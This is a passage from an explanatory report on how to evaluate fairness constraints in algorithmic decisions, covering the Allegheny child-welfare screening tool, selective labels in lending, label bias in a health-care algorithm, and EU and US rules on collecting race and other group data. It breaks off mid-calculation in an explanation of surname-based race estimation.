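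The trial did not run exactly as designed. Because of a software error, the randomisation of some families depended on the number of siblings, and the researchers had to correct for this. About 80 children in the control group had a score available because their family's make-up had changed. The score was temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children who should have had one. Their outcomes resembled the control group's, as would be expected if the score made the difference.

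Staff may also learn from the model and start to treat control cases differently, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Grimon and Mills found no sign of this, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

The agency investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score. With the score, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% (p = 0.068), and an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The staff apparently made better choices about which families to visit, although they didn't visit more of the families with high scores.

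### Difference-in-differences

Often the change has already happened, everywhere and at once. A simple comparison of before and after would then credit the constraint with everything else that changed in the meantime. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group that the constraint did not affect:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

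Suppose the gap in selection rates falls from 12 to 7 points in an office that adopts a constraint, and from 11 to 9 in an office that doesn't. The constraint's estimated effect on the gap is (7 − 12) − (9 − 11) = −3 points. The other 2 points of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the constraint the gaps at the two offices would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different sizes. Nobody can observe this directly, so the usual check is whether the gaps moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but it could still fail in the year of the change.

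### Before and after the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The fullest example of rebuilding a baseline comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that estimates how likely a court is to remove a child from home within two years. Call screeners see a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report. If the score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception.

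The tool has no fairness constraint. It doesn't use race as an input, but nothing in its training limits the difference between groups. So we can apply the method of the studies below, but not their results, to fairness constraints.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, asked whether the tool changed the gap between black and white families. They used 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019 in which screeners could decide whether to investigate. Most of the reports were of neglect, and about half involved a black child, in a county where 13.5% of residents are black.

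The county had recorded its old decisions, but no scores existed before the tool. The researchers therefore used scores calculated retroactively with the tool's third version for reports going back to January 2013. This let them compare black and white families with the same score before and after the tool was introduced. The match is imperfect because some of the underlying records may have changed since the call, and for most of the period after 2016 screeners saw scores from earlier versions.

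The main comparison is a difference-in-differences that compares black and white families instead of the two offices. It subtracts the change in the investigation rate for white families from the change for black families. The tool affected white families too, so the result is the change in the gap between the groups, not the tool's effect on either group.

| Measure | Black–white gap before the tool | Estimated change |
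|---|---|---|
| Investigated, all discretionary reports | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Investigated, allowing for score and type of report | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Investigated, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| Child removed within three months, no control group | 3.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Child removed within three months, with control group | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

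The 3.3-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 4.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The fall was concentrated among the highest scores, where the county investigates by default, and Rittenhouse and colleagues think the default caused much of it. If so, a tool that only displayed a score might have had a different effect.

A weakness of the estimate for investigations is that it has no comparison group unaffected by the tool. It assumes that, without the tool, the rates for black and white families would have moved in parallel. The gap between them showed no consistent trend before 2016, which supports that assumption. Measured year by year, however, the gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then rebounded. The reduction lasted only among the highest-scoring reports.

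Sources also disagree about what else changed in 2016. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the tool was unrelated to other changes in screening. But *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which the county commissioned from Stanford researchers, lists several changes that accompanied the tool. The county had required a preliminary home visit for many households with a child under seven, and it lowered that age to four. It also added new grounds for such visits. Call screeners, who had previously gathered information for supervisors to use in making decisions, took on a larger role in recommending them. Any of these changes could have affected black and white families differently, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute their effects to the tool.

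Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince left out August to November 2016. In those months the software produced a score only if the county already had a record of a child on the report, so many babies received no score.

For removals, the researchers did have a control group. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it, so the tool could not affect whether those families were investigated. If some other policy had been reducing racial gaps in removals, the gap should have narrowed among these mandatory investigations too. It narrowed by only 0.1 points, compared with 1.8 points among the discretionary reports over the same years. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the 1.7-point fall, or 48% of the earlier gap.

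This design is cleverer than the one for investigations, but its estimate is less certain. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 3.5 points to no fall. Older records of mandatory investigations no longer exist because the authorities used to expunge them, so the comparison starts in 2015 and has only about a year and a half of data from before the tool. The control group is also no use for the screening result, because the county investigated all of these families both before and after the tool was introduced.

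Investigators never saw the scores, so any effect on removals must have come from a change in which families they visited. A gap of this kind can close because the agency investigates fewer black families or because it investigates more white ones. Rittenhouse and colleagues define a missed case as a report that staff chose not to investigate and that ended with a child in foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports about white families and from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports about black families. The researchers interpret the larger proportional fall for white families as a sign that the tool mainly added high-risk white families to the investigations.

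Two of the three researchers have a stake in the result. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that the county contracted them to build the tool, that they still work with it on other projects, and that they have interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting. Rittenhouse discloses no such tie. An analyst's hopes can influence the choices that matter most here, such as which years to include and which control group to use. These interests don't make the result wrong, and other researchers can ask the county for the same data. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool, although Grimon and Mills ran that tool's trial with funding from a Princeton research centre.

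The county's own evaluation found larger reductions than the 2026 article did. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the tool reduced the gap in investigations by 83% among the highest-risk reports, compared with 65% in the article, and the gap in removals by 73%, compared with 48%. The removal figures aren't directly comparable, because the county counted only investigated reports.

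An agency that added a fairness constraint to a similar score could copy the design. It would score its old cases with both the constrained and the unconstrained model, compare the gap before and after the switch, and use decisions the model does not influence as a control.

### The same tool against other baselines

Other researchers judged the same tool much less favorably. In 2022, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared staff who used the tool with the tool on its own. After the county sent them corrected data, they repeated the comparison in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The new figures cover discretionary reports from 2015 to 2018 and include all three systems.

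| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Comparing the first two rows shows that the tool slightly reduced racial disparity, while comparing the last two shows that the tool is biased and that staff removed more than half of its disparity.

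Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the tool-alone baseline as "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair objection to using the baseline to measure what the county did. The baseline is still useful for understanding what the score adds to the process and what would happen if busy screeners began to follow the score automatically.

Another problem with the 17.9-point figure is that the two systems differ in how many families they investigate as well as in how they choose them. The tool-alone rule investigates every child whom the tool labels high risk, which is 58% of all children, while staff investigated about 47% of the black and white children. If the county had investigated only the children in the tool's top category, for whom an investigation is the default, it would have investigated 32.5% of black children and 20.8% of white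 children, a gap of 11.7 points. That gap is smaller, but the impact ratio is worse, at 0.64 instead of 0.74. The tool alone produces a larger disparity than the staff at either cut-off, but how much larger depends on the cut-off and the measure.

Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by holding the number of investigations constant. They ranked the control group's children by score and asked what would have happened if the agency had investigated the top 30%. Using the tool alone, the agency would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without it. Staff with the tool had the smallest disparities of the three systems, though some of the estimates were imprecise. The evidence on black children is limited because the trial included only about 170 of them.

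One of Cheng's co-authors visited the Allegheny call centre and explains in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a post for the computing research lab GroupLens, how staff reduced the disparity. Staff thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies, which black families more often had. A few deliberately tried to counteract racial disparities. Most said they were simply looking at the whole situation, and treated an old prison sentence as background instead of counting it against the parent.

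The corrected data give reason to be cautious about rebuilt baselines in general. The number of children fell from 51,750 in the first analysis to 35,697 in the second, mainly because the county supplied a better way to identify individual children and families with open cases. The main conclusion held, but the accuracy comparison reversed. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it in the first analysis and 2 points less accurate in the second. Stapleton and colleagues now say that no clear conclusion about accuracy is possible.

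In *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, used yet another baseline, comparing the tool with other ways of designing it. It applied a 2021 version of the tool to records from 2010 to 2014. One design choice was to show screeners a single result for a household with several children, which depends on the highest-scoring child. Under that policy, the tool would have labelled 33% of black households high risk, against 20% of other households. On children's individual scores, the groups were much closer, except at the very top and bottom of the scale.

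They also retrained the model without data on juvenile probation, which 27% of black households and 9% of others had in their records. The AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, while the share of affected families labelled high risk fell by more than 10%. Of all the Allegheny studies, this comes closest to evaluating a fairness constraint, because it compares a model with a modified version of itself on the same cases. It covers only the tool's labels, so it can't show whether changing them would have changed anyone's decision. The researchers decline to say whether the tool is "fair".

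Much of the dispute therefore comes from the choice of baseline. The tool alone could produce larger disparities than the staff, and another design could have produced smaller ones, even if the staff became a little more even-handed after they got the tool.

The size of that last change is still disputed, even though both estimates nominally use the same baseline. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a fall of 3.3 points, while the table above implies 0.7. The larger figure compares reports and uses data from 2010 onward, while the smaller one compares children and starts in 2015. The starting year probably matters, since the gap just before the tool was introduced was smaller than its average over the earlier years. An evaluator who chooses "staff before the tool" as the baseline still has to decide which staff and which years to include.

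Another possible baseline is the earlier trend, projected forward. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the investigation rate had been falling before the tool was introduced and then stopped falling, especially for black children. Black children were investigated about as often as the earlier average, but more often than the projected rate. The projection assumes that the decline would have continued, which nobody can check.

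The county argues that the tool should be compared with other ways of helping screeners decide, such as the manual risk assessments many agencies use. Allegheny had no structured assessment before 2016, and none of these studies tested the tool against one.

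## Missing and unreliable outcomes

Even with a good baseline, comparing two systems' error rates requires knowing which people were truly positive. Many organisations learn this for only some of the people they make decisions about. A lender sees whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determined whose outcomes could be seen. Other organisations have an outcome for everyone, but it is a poor measure of what they want to know.

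D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering missing outcomes while consulting for a microlending company. Repayment records showed who was right when the company's officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there was no record when the officers had refused a loan that the model would have approved. Fairness constraints often work by approving more people from the disadvantaged group, so much of their effect falls on applicants with no repayment record.

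### Which criteria survive

Suppose a lender has these records for two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 700 | 400 |
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 320 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 300 | 600 |

The selection rates are 70% and 40%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.57. Demographic parity and the four-fifths rule depend only on selection rates, so missing outcomes don't affect them. The lender also knows that 90% of approved borrowers in A repaid, compared with 80% in B.

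Equal opportunity is harder to check, because the true positive rate depends on people the lender turned away:

true positive rate = repaid / (repaid + u)

Here u is the number of rejected applicants who would have repaid. In group A, u can be anywhere from 0 to 300, so the true positive rate is between 630/930, or 67.7%, and 100%. In group B, u can be anywhere from 0 to 600, so the rate is between 320/920, or 34.8%, and 100%. A's rate could therefore be anywhere from 65 points higher than B's to 32 points lower, so even the sign of the gap is unknown. The false positive rate is between 18.9% and 100% for A and between 11.8% and 100% for B, so equalised odds cannot be checked either.

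Leaving out the rejected applicants makes the true positive rate 630/630 in A and 320/320 in B, because everyone left in the data was approved. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal-opportunity gap calculated this way is always zero. It would be zero even if a lender rejected nearly everyone in group B.

### Conclusions that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

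Models can sometimes be compared with current practice even when the bounds on each group's error rates are wide. Suppose a constrained model makes the same decisions as the officers for 920 people in group B and approves the other 80, whom the officers rejected. The 920 shared decisions don't affect the difference in errors, so the model makes between 80 fewer errors than the officers, if all 80 people would repay, and 80 more, if all would default. D'Amour explains that the uncertainty about a new model's errors depends on how many people it would approve whom the existing process refused. A small adjustment to current practice is therefore much easier to evaluate than a complete replacement.

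Sometimes the existing records are enough to show that a rule is worse than it needs to be. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the accuracy-fairness frontier in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. A rule is on this frontier if no other rule could lower either group's error rate, or narrow the gap in selection rates, without making another of these three measures worse. To test a rule, they assume it was right about everyone whose outcome is unknown, filling in each missing outcome with the rule's own decision. If another rule still improves one of the measures without worsening the others, the rule being tested can't be on the frontier.

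Suppose a lender's current model approves a certain type of applicant. The lender's officers lent to 80 of the last 100 such people, and 60 of those borrowers defaulted. Even if the other 20 would all have repaid, refusing everyone of this type would cause 40 errors, while approving them all would cause 60. If the officers had lent to only 30 people and 25 had defaulted, either policy could cause fewer errors, depending on how many of the other 70 would have repaid.

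When a rule fails the test, Liu and colleagues can construct a single alternative that lowers both groups' error rates without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. It doesn't use group membership to make decisions. This could be useful in US employment cases, where a practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's legitimate interests equally well.

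The result covers error counts combined with demographic parity, so it does not help with equal opportunity. It also requires some known repayments and some known defaults among every type of applicant. A rule that passes the test might still be poor, since the test resolves every uncertainty in the rule's favor. The method has not yet been applied to real data.

### Assuming that the records explain the decisions

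To get a single figure, an evaluator has to assume something about the rejected applicants. The usual assumption is that selection depended only on recorded features, which implies that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same features. Suppose the lender in the example recorded whether each applicant had a steady income.

| | Applicants | Approved | Repaid | Repayment rate |
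|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, steady income | 700 | 600 | 552 | 92% |
| Group A, irregular income | 300 | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| Group B, steady income | 400 | 300 | 255 | 85% |
| Group B, irregular income | 600 | 100 | 65 | 65% |

Imputation fills in the missing outcomes with predictions. Among the people the lender rejected in group B, we would expect 85 of the 100 with steady incomes and 325 of the 500 with irregular incomes to repay. The true positive rate is then 320/(320 + 410), or 43.8%. The same calculation for group A gives 71.8%, so the gap is 28 points.

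Weighting gives the same answer without predicting any outcomes. Each approved applicant also represents similar people whom the lender rejected. In group B, an approved applicant with a steady income counts as 400/300 people, and one with an irregular income counts as 600/100, or six. The weighted number of people who would repay is 255 × 4/3 + 65 × 6 = 730, as before. With dozens of features instead of one, the two methods can disagree, and statisticians often combine them so that one can correct the other's errors.

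Both methods fail if the officers knew something that isn't in the records. For example, an officer may have had a good reason to turn down an applicant after an awkward interview. Rejected applicants would then have repaid less often than approved applicants with the same income, and 43.8% would be too low.

Weighting also needs some approved applicants of every type. If the lender had approved only five of the 600 people with irregular incomes, each would count as 120 people, and a single default would change the estimated number of creditworthy applicants by 120. If it had approved none, the data would contain no repayment outcomes for that type. Imputation would still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from other types of applicants.

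Imputation errors also distort estimates more for the group that the lender rejects more often. If the predictions for rejected applicants are 10 points too high in both groups, the estimated share of creditworthy people is 3 points too high in A and 6 points too high in B. Valdrighi and colleagues derive this relationship and warn that an algorithm trained to close the gap in imputed data may do so by exploiting the prediction errors, without changing the real gap.

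Their own method limits both the imputed gap and the likely size of the prediction errors. To reduce those errors, it approves some applicants whose predictions are uncertain and trains on their outcomes. They tested it in a simulated lending market where a borrower's credit score rises after a repayment and falls after a default, so lending decisions affect later applicants' scores. Methods that checked fairness only among approved borrowers ended with true positive rates 30 to 41 points apart, similar to the 38-point gap for an algorithm with no fairness constraint. The new method reduced the gap to 3 points, compared with 5 for an algorithm that had access to every outcome.

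The improvement reduced the final balance: both methods started with 1,000 units of money, but the algorithm that ignored fairness finished with about 1,625 and the new method with 1,246. In a simulation of school admissions with a different fairness measure, no method reached the target of 5 points, and the new one only matched the all-seeing algorithm at 12. The simulations used real data but an invented model of how people respond to decisions, so the results test the method but do not forecast outcomes for any lender.

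Using a model on a new population adds a further difficulty. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine weighting and imputation to handle missing outcomes and a change of population together. They trained models on intensive-care records from one US hospital and estimated how well the models would predict in three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The outcomes were laboratory results, such as a blood marker of heart trouble, which exist only for patients whose clinicians ordered the test.

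When the researchers simulated the outcomes, and so knew the right answer, their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. With real outcomes, where the right answer is unknown, correcting only for the missing tests gave much lower estimates of the model's error in several cases, including the heart marker at two hospitals. The researchers also simulated a hidden factor that affected both who was tested and the test results, and every method they tried became more biased as the factor grew stronger.

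Ulichney and Coston note that researchers can't use data to directly test the assumption that recorded features explain selection. Their method also estimates a model's average error over a whole population, so someone studying fairness would have to apply it to each group separately, with fewer people in each.

### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

An evaluator can use sensitivity analysis to relax the assumption by degrees. Suppose the officers had some skill, and the rejected applicants in each group would have repaid up to 20 percentage points less often than the records suggest. The true positive rate would then be between 71.8% and 77.0% in A and between 43.8% and 52.5% in B. The gap would be between 19 and 33 points, so its sign would no longer be in doubt.

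It also helps to calculate how far off the estimate for B would have to be for the gap to disappear. If A's estimate is right, B's rate matches it only if about 21% of B's rejected applicants would have repaid, instead of the estimated 68%. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) suggests comparing such figures informally with the effects of recorded factors. If the lender had not recorded income, the estimate for B's rejected applicants would have been 80%, which is 12 points higher. To close the gap, a hidden factor would need to shift the estimate by 47 points, about four times as much. Such a factor is possible, but anyone who believes it exists should be able to suggest what it might be.

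### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Some officers approve more applicants than others. If the lender assigns applications to them roughly at random, the lenient officers' files include outcomes for some applicants whom the strict officers would have rejected. Ben-Michael and colleagues list several studies that use such differences to compare algorithms with human decision-makers.

Suppose the figures for group B came from strict officers, and that lenient officers handled another 1,000 randomly assigned applicants from the group. The lenient officers approved 600, of whom 450 repaid and 150 defaulted. Because assignment was random, both sets of applicants contain about the same number of creditworthy people. That number must be at least 450, because 450 repaid, and at most 850, because 150 defaulted. The strict officers' true positive rate therefore lies between 320/850 (37.6%) and 320/450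 (71.1%). This range is still wide, but its upper limit has fallen by 29 points without any assumption about why officers approved or rejected applicants.

Getting a single figure requires more assumptions. The lenient officers approved 200 more people and received 130 more repayments. If they approved everyone the strict officers would have approved, then 65% of the extra borrowers repaid, and an evaluator could extrapolate from that rate to the people whom both kinds of officer reject. However, the two kinds of officer may favor different applicants. D'Amour explains that nobody can check how far their approvals would overlap, since no applicant gets a decision from both. The extrapolation also assumes that the remaining 400 people would repay about as often as the 200 extra borrowers, when they may well be worse risks. If the lender sends difficult cases to its most experienced officers,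 the assignment isn't random and even the bounds are wrong.

Random assignment also lets a trial measure the difference between two systems' error rates exactly, even though it can't measure either error rate, which is especially relevant to trials of fairness constraints. Let G be the number of creditworthy people in each set of 1,000 applicants. The strict officers' errors are the 80 loans that defaulted plus the G − 320 creditworthy people they rejected, or G − 240. The lenient officers' errors are 150 + (G − 450), or G − 300. The lenient officers therefore make 60 fewer errors per 1,000 applicants, whatever G is. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove the general result.

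In the Dane County trial, showing the judge the risk score did not change the overall error rate. No arm of the trial used the score alone, so its errors could only be bounded, but the bounds were tight enough to show that it would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. The score tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

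A lender could randomise applicants between a constrained and an unconstrained model in the same way. Within group B, the ratio of the two models' true positive rates is the ratio of repaid loans, because G cancels out. The lender would learn whether the constraint helped creditworthy people in B, and by what proportion. It wouldn't learn how far B was behind A, because the two groups can have different numbers of creditworthy people.

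### Approving a random sample

The most convincing remedy is to approve a few randomly chosen applicants who would normally be rejected. Suppose the lender does this for 10% of its rejected applicants, and 21 of the 30 in group A and 33 of the 60 in group B repay. The estimated true positive rates are then 75% for A (about 71% to 80%, allowing for sampling error) and 49% for B (about 44% to 56%). The lender now knows that A's rate is higher, without assuming anything about why its officers rejected anyone.

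In this example, getting the answer leads to 36 defaults, which hurt the borrowers as well as the lender. The lender can reduce this harm by sampling more heavily among people who only just missed the cut-off, provided it records each person's chance of approval and weights the results accordingly. The sample also has to stay random. If loan officers quietly remove the applicants who worry them most, those applicants' outcomes will again be missing.

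A hospital that withholds a test from most patients can easily give it to a few more, but randomly releasing defendants whom a judge considers dangerous is much harder to justify. Valdrighi and colleagues, whose method depends on approving uncertain applicants, accept that learning by trial may be infeasible when the stakes are high. In those settings, an evaluator may have to settle for bounds.

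### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

Complete records can be misleading too. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but they record who is arrested again. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the term label bias for systematic error in the recorded outcome. Label bias is more serious for a fairness evaluation than random mistakes, which mostly add noise, because the error can be larger in one group than in another.

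The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They found that it predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. Patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically identified for the extra-care programme.

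The score was close to fair as a prediction of cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic identification, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the difference to spending. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they had less access to care and less reason to trust it.

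To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of those identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. No retrained model produced the 46.5% figure. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict. The figure is often misunderstood. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), for example, attributes it to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

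The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted, and the change was smaller.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
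| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of black patients, and the model that predicted illness was still reasonably good at finding expensive patients. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

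The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among black patients with the same score by 84%. This reduction was calculated from existing records. At the time of writing, the researchers only hoped to see the change in a future version of the product, so the result doesn't show what happened to patients.

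### Satisfying a constraint on a biased label

None of the three retrained models had a fairness constraint. Adding one to a model that predicts cost might not have helped, because the constraint would use the same label. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 300 need extra care. In group A, all 300 have high costs. In group B, only 150 do, because the others can't get the treatment they need. A model that flags exactly the high-cost patients satisfies equalised odds with cost as the outcome, but it misses 150 patients in group B who need extra care.

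| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost patients selected | 240 of 300 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Other patients selected | 70 of 700 (10%) | 85 of 850 (10%) |
| Patients in need selected | 240 of 300 (80%) | 135 of 300 (45%) |

The last row shows the result if the model can't distinguish the 150 low-cost patients in need from other low-cost patients, and so selects 10% of them. The measured difference between the groups is zero, yet a patient in need has an 80% chance of help in one group and a 45% chance in the other. Tightening the constraint can't help, because ε is already 0. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that a system like this, "competently predicting the wrong thing", can pass an audit.

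A demographic parity check would have revealed a disparity here, since the model selects 31% of group A and 20.5% of group B. But nobody could tell whether the difference was justified without a better measure of need.

Testing the model on fresh data doesn't reveal the problem either, since the fresh data contain the same label. It can even lead an evaluator to choose the worse of two models. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes the neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better but may predict crime worse. They show that leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, given the other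 features, it is correlated in opposite directions with the recorded outcome and the true one. The evaluator can measure only the correlation with the recorded outcome, and has to argue for the other from knowledge of how the records were produced.

Sensitivity analysis also works for biased labels. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) applies it to the COMPAS data by supposing that white defendants reoffend as often as black defendants but that the police catch fewer of the white reoffenders. For each error measure, some pattern of undetected reoffending would make the two groups equal on that measure, but the pattern is different for each one, so no single pattern accounts for all the disparities.

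The best solution is a better label, if one exists. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the AEquity tool could identify the least biased of the three health-care labels from the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. Such a tool can only choose among recorded outcomes. If the only label is a person's judgement, as in Amsterdam's welfare pilot, the evaluator first has to check whether different people would have judged the same case the same way.

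## Missing and estimated group membership

Even with reliable outcome data for everyone, an evaluator can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to each one. Many organisations have years of financial or medical data about people whose race, ethnicity or disability they have never recorded.

### Why organisations lack the data

Data on group membership is often missing because the law restricts collecting or recording it. US lenders generally may not ask about race, EU law restricts records of ethnicity and health, and US employers generally may not ask about a disability before making a job offer.

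People can also decline to state their group, as some job candidates did at the hiring-software company pymetrics. This distorts fairness measurements most when the decision affects who answers. Suppose a classifier selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B. In A, selected and rejected people are equally likely to state their group. In B, 80% of selected people state it, but only 50% of rejected people do. Out of 1,000 people in B, the data would then include 320 selected and 300 rejected people, so B's selection rate would appear to be 52%, and the gap between the groups would appear to be 8 points instead of 20.

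Some organisations would also rather not have race data, because it could reveal a disparity they would have to explain in court, and a rejected applicant could claim that staff had used it against her.

### The rules in the European Union

The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health, which covers most information about disability. They do not include sex or age, so it is legally easier to evaluate a model by sex than by ethnicity.

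One exception is explicit consent, although the people who consent may not resemble those who refuse. Another covers processing that serves a substantial public interest and has a basis in law. The AI Act of 2024 provided such a basis for bias testing, but only for companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that provision and replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a. It also covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems. These newcomers may process special categories only to deal with biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

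- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
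- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards. The final text requires both.

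Two of the conditions could hinder a good evaluation. The ban on sharing may prevent an outside auditor from receiving the data. Under the deletion rule, an organisation that corrects a bias may have to collect group membership again to check whether the correction lasted.

Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, well before most organisations have to test anything. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine training data for bias, start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For everyone except providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a only gives permission and explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

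### The rules in US lending

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* prohibits lenders from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a loan, with a few exceptions.

The most useful exception for a fairness evaluation is the self-test, a study that a lender runs to check its own compliance. The Federal Reserve (2003) introduced it when it was responsible for Regulation B. If the lender meets certain conditions, the results are privileged, which restricts regulators' and plaintiffs' access to them. The lender must tell applicants that they don't have to answer, that it is asking to monitor its compliance, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or their refusal. It must also tell them if it will record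 some of the information based on their appearance or surname when they don't answer.

Mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex. If applicants refuse, the CFPB requires the lender to record these details, as far as possible, from their appearance or surname. Official mortgage data therefore mix people's own answers with guesses, and an evaluator should analyse the two separately. The CFPB will require small-business lenders to collect similar data about owners from 1 January 2028. Nothing comparable exists for credit cards, car loans or personal loans.

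The legal reason to run such tests has become weaker. In April 2026 the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effects (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July. It could reduce litigation risk for banks, according to a briefing by the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine, *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. Another law firm's briefing, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, warns that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. A lender that accepts that reading has less to fear from holding race data, but also less reason to collect them.

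### Estimating race from surname and address

When nobody may ask, evaluators often estimate. The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which government agencies and companies both use, including Meta for its advertising system. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the country with a given surname and updates it with the person's address:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σₖ [P(k | s) × P(g | k)]

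Here r is a race, s is a surname, and g is a small area such as a census block group. P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r, and P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in area g. The sum in the denominator runs over every race k, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a country has 200 million white and 40 million black residents and no one else. A woman's surname belongs to white people 60% of the time and to black people 40% of the time. She lives in an area with 300 white and 700 black residents. The area contains 1.5 of every million white people in the country and 17.5 of every million black people. The probability that she is black is therefore

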